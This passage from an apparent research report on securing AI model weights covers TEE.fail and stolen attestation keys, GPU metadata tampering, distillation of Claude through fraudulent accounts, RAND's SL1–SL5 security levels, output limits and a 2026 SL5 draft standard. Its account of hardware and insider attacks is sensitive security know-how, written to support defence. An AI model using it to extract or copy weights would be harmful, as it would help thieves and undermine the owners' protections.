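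A stolen attestation key does more damage than a break-in at one server. Its holder can sign a false statement that an unprotected machine is a genuine TEE, and a key broker that trusts the signature will send that machine the model's key. OPAQUE's standard has the same weakness, because a signature made with a stolen key is still valid. The researchers also showed that the stolen keys defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies partly on the CPU's attestation. According to SecurityWeek, this lets attackers run AI workloads with no TEE protection.

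Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected by the attack, but says physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on its servers with older DDR4 memory. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that AMD also considers TEE.fail out of scope and plans no firmware updates. It adds that Intel cannot fix the underlying problem with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale.

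In an August 2025 NVIDIA white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and give devices attached to a server's DDR memory as an example. Two months later, TEE.fail succeeded through DDR memory, which is in the half of the system that NVIDIA does not make.

Whether TEE.fail matters to a model's owner depends on who has physical access to the servers. A company that runs its models in its own guarded building can still use a TEE to keep out remote intruders and most of its own administrators. A company that rents servers and relies on confidential computing to avoid having to trust the operator has a bigger problem, because the operator has physical access. An attestation does not normally show where a machine is or who can physically reach it, so the owner has to establish that in some other way.

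Software attacks don't require physical access to the data centre. Gu and colleagues cite a series of flaws in Intel's and AMD's TEEs that require prompt firmware and microcode updates. Attestations include software versions, so a key holder can withhold keys from a machine that has not installed the updates.

The researchers also examined the H100 from the position of a hostile host. They found that the system encrypts the contents of the commands it sends to the GPU but leaves most of the metadata readable, and that a host could tamper with some of that metadata to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The timing of large transfers may also reveal their size. None of this exposes weights directly. The researchers reported the findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata too. They could not judge the path that ordinary GPU programs use to move their data, which an owner of weights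 would most want checked, because NVIDIA does not publish the code.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip. It uses ciphers that let a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result, so the machine never holds the plain data or the key. But it is very slow. THOR, a research system from 2024, took about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a language model of about 110 million parameters that a GPU runs in a fraction of a second without encryption. THOR also encrypted only the user's text and left the weights readable to the server, while a model's owner needs the weights hidden. Encrypting the weights as well would require even more computation for each multiplication.

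### Copying a model through its answers

Neither confidential computing nor homomorphic encryption prevents distillation, in which a customer trains another model on the original's replies. ATLAS counts such imitation as a form of intellectual property theft. The imitation has different weights but can reproduce much of the skill that was expensive to develop. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A provider can make distillation harder by verifying customers, limiting how much each account can ask and looking for groups of accounts that behave alike.

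## Encryption in RAND's security levels and the debate on weight theft

How much protection a model needs depends on who is likely to try to steal it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND sorted attackers into five classes and described a security level to match each, from SL1 to SL5.

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, and six were government specialists in information security. From the interviews and published cases, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach the weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as unpatched software and stolen passwords. Seven involve physical access, up to armed break-ins and military takeover, and five involve people, such as bribery or getting an agent hired.

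RAND drew on ATLAS for its list of attack methods but did not organise the list by it, because ATLAS covers many kinds of attack on AI systems and RAND wanted to concentrate on the theft of weights. RAND also wanted to avoid giving readers outside the security industry another set of terms. Its list estimates how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each method. ATLAS has no such estimates, so RAND's list is more useful for judging how much encryption contributes.

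### Encryption from SL1 to SL5

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What RAND asks for on encryption |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | At least 256-bit encryption in storage, with all keys in a key management system |
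| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No stronger cipher, but separate machines for weights and keys |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, when available |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network or specialised hardware, and no way to recover a lost key |

Moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys adds little protection against today's thieves, since no existing computer could try 2^128 keys. SL2's rules on handling keys matter more. At SL1, a company could leave the key in a file next to the weights and still meet the encryption requirement. At SL2, it has to keep every key in a key management system and require authentication before anyone uses one. SL2 also confines weights to servers, so nobody may keep a copy on a laptop. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it calls them one of the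 biggest risks at that level.

At SL3, RAND turns to the people and programs that use the weights after decryption. Even authorised staff may not read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. RAND suggests three ways for staff to work instead:

- through reviewed functions that return only text or the results of a training step
- with any code they like, on a server that limits how much data can leave
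- freely, on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave

Even an interface function that returns one weight at a time can expose all the weights, because a program can call it repeatedly. RAND adds that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how models work inside) gives full access to the weights, so it satisfies none of the three.

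RAND introduces confidential computing at SL4, but simply enabling it does not meet RAND's conditions. The TEE must protect against physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs lacked this protection, and a year later the TEE.fail attack showed the same weakness in the CPUs they depend on. The key that encrypts the weights must also originate inside the TEE and stay there. The usual practice of releasing a key to the TEE after attestation does not meet this condition as worded, although the TEE could re-encrypt the weights under its own key once they arrive. Finally, the TEE may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses. An administrator who can open a session inside the virtual machine would break this rule. Read literally, these conditions probably exclude most confidential GPU services available to rent today.

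RAND offers two arrangements for SL5. A company can keep the weights on a completely isolated network that lets no more than 50 GB out each month by any means. Or it can put them in a device like a hardware security module that holds the weights, not just their keys, and allows only inference (running the model) and fine-tuning. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It asked for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of the American standard FIPS 140-3, which is presumably a mistake, because that standard has only four levels.

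SL5 also includes an irrecoverable-key policy, under which the company keeps no other way to retrieve data if staff lose the key. This makes sense when the attacker is a state, since any recovery procedure gives it another way to reach the data. But RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so losing one key could be very expensive. A company following the policy would presumably want a second authorised copy of the model under a different key.

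### Disagreements over access and output limits

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but disagreed more at each higher level. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND takes a position between the two. It considers SL5 worth working towards, but wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

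They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on reducing the number to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code under an output limit, up to 50 to work with the weights on an isolated network and up to 20 to make copies. RAND argues that restricted interfaces ease the conflict because they let more people use a model without being able to take it.

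Output limits provoked what RAND calls "heated debate". Supporters considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while critics thought them ineffective and very disruptive. RAND's example figures help explain the dispute. The one-terabyte model described earlier has a trillion weights at one byte each, but RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only four bits per weight, or 500 GB. A researcher with a quota of 1 GB a month, one of RAND's suggestions, would need almost 42 years to take that much. Someone who controlled 50 such accounts, RAND's example of an upper limit, would need ten months.

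RAND also suggests capping total output at less than 1% of the model's size per year. For this model, everyone together would share less than 10 GB, but a single researcher's quota is 12 GB, so the two suggestions conflict at this size. A cap strict enough to stop a group of thieves would leave researchers very little to work with, though a larger model would ease the problem.

By contrast, RAND found "overwhelming agreement" among experts that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights, and many of them raised it independently. RAND described the technology as "not production-ready" in mid-2024, so the experts were endorsing mainly its potential. RAND also found that they agreed more on which measures to include than on which ones contribute most. The report therefore doesn't show how much of a level's protection comes from encryption.

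### Why encryption cannot make up for other gaps

RAND argues that investing more against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another, because different categories can give a thief independent routes to the weights. For example, a company may protect its main copy very well and still lose the model through a forgotten second copy.

If a thief has three independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If perfect encryption closes one route, the chance falls only to 75%.

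RAND's bribery estimates illustrate the same point with less artificial numbers. Against a company with only SL1 security, RAND gives the most capable criminal groups a 60–80% chance of bribing someone in a way that helps them steal the weights, and top-priority state operations a chance above 80%. These figures are rounded expert opinions, and success means progress towards stealing the weights, not necessarily completing the theft. A longer encryption key would not change the estimates, because a bribed employee may already have permission to decrypt the weights.

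RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer has to hold even if an attacker has defeated all the others. Access control and encryption therefore count as a single layer if one stolen account can both open the storage system and unwrap the key. Separate accounts for storage and keys, run by different administrators, would come closer to two layers.

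### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5, RAND's highest level. ItLists requirements for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose participants include decision-makers at AI labs, chip providers and national security leaders, according to the project's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The project wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

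Under the draft, a company keeps its most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks each at a single site. The weights reach the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) in encrypted form. The chip blocks the host computer from the relevant memory, decrypts the weights, and re-encrypts any data before the host can read it. It keeps its keys in a secure component that the host cannot reach, and the links between chips carry only encrypted data.

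This design would reduce the owner's dependence on the CPU, the part that TEE.fail exploited. Current products don't fully support it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on a CPU's TEE to isolate memory and verify code. They urge labs to approach chip makers early, because new security features take years to develop.

They also warn that signed code can leak weights. A compromised host could extract data by running approved operations in an unintended order. The chip's firmware could check the order of operations, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, a lab could allow only larger blocks of code that it has verified both individually and in combination. The drafters list as an open question whether either method is feasible for training and interpretability work.

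The draft requires network links between sites to use two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Cables that carry Weight Enclave traffic out of the secure area need physical protection even when the traffic is encrypted. US rules for secure government facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic, so the drafters are being unusually cautious about relying on encryption.

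Thiergart and colleagues' final safeguard is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, which should prevent theft even if every other measure fails. They therefore favour output limits, which divided RAND's experts, but they have not yet chosen a figure. They acknowledge that the method works only while models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. To save capacity, a lab could strip a model's written reasoning from its answers before sending them out.

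Under the limit, companies that want to train one model at several sites would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which may make such training impractical. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance link against a state, and have asked for evidence.

### Confidential computing as a priority in 2026

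Experts have remained enthusiastic about confidential computing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 14 specialists from industry, government and civil society to rate possible AI security projects. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft, intelligence sharing with AI labs, and frameworks for controlling what AI agents may do. The specialists also disagreed less about it than about any of the other 19 priorities in the published table.

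It had the lowest cost-effectiveness score in the same table, 0.02, compared with 2.29 for a shared library of security resources. The researchers calculated the score as

importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

An important project therefore scores badly if it is difficult and many others are already working on it. A bad score suggests that one more project would add little, but it doesn't mean that using the technology is a poor investment. The score is rough because seven people estimated the effort and the researchers could count only the existing projects they found.

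Gekker and colleagues describe the leading labs as converging on confidential computing. OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators, Anthropic has co-written a white paper on confidential inference, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. These are statements of intent and don't show that any lab protects its main models this way. According to the same paper, developers' safety policies require stronger controls for highly capable models, "possibly including confidential computing".

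The paper says major collaborations are under way between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon, but it finds a "substantial" gap between demonstrations and production systems. Companies still have trouble managing keys at scale, fitting attestation into their software releases and investigating incidents without looking inside the TEE. These operational problems now look like a bigger obstacle than speed, which is no longer a strong objection for large models.

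Even a well-run TEE may not be enough for SL5. Gekker and colleagues argue that TEEs were never meant to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries, because they depend on dozens of components and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. They propose a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computing inside. It would have no operating system and accept only a few kinds of request. It is similar to the device RAND imagined in 2024, which ranked eighth in importance. They estimate that the module is several years from production, and it would not prevent distillation.

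The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them share contributors. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both RAND's 2024 report and *AI Security Priorities*. Gekker and his co-author Omer Nevo also advised on the SL5 draft. Both men work with Lahav at Irregular, a security company that co-wrote Anthropic's white paper under its former name, Pattern Labs. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from some of its recommendations, chiefly auditing and red-teaming. These ties don't change the merits of the case for confidential computing, but they mean that three groups did not reach it independently.

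### Algorithmic insights

A competitor can also gain from a lab's methods without taking its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026), applies the 2024 framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five security levels for these insights, matched to the framework's classes of attacker.

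Encryption protects research insights less well than it protects weights. Weights are a large digital object that a company can lock away, and few people need to read them directly. Insights are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and some are short enough to pass on in conversation. A company can encrypt the document that describes a new training method, but the researchers who use the method have to understand it.

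Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that each person learns only what their job requires and few people know a complete insight. Against the strongest states, this could involve isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These measures would disrupt research much more than encrypting files does. A lab might accept them for only a few insights, particularly since a thief who learns a method still has to pay for the data and computing power to train a model with it.
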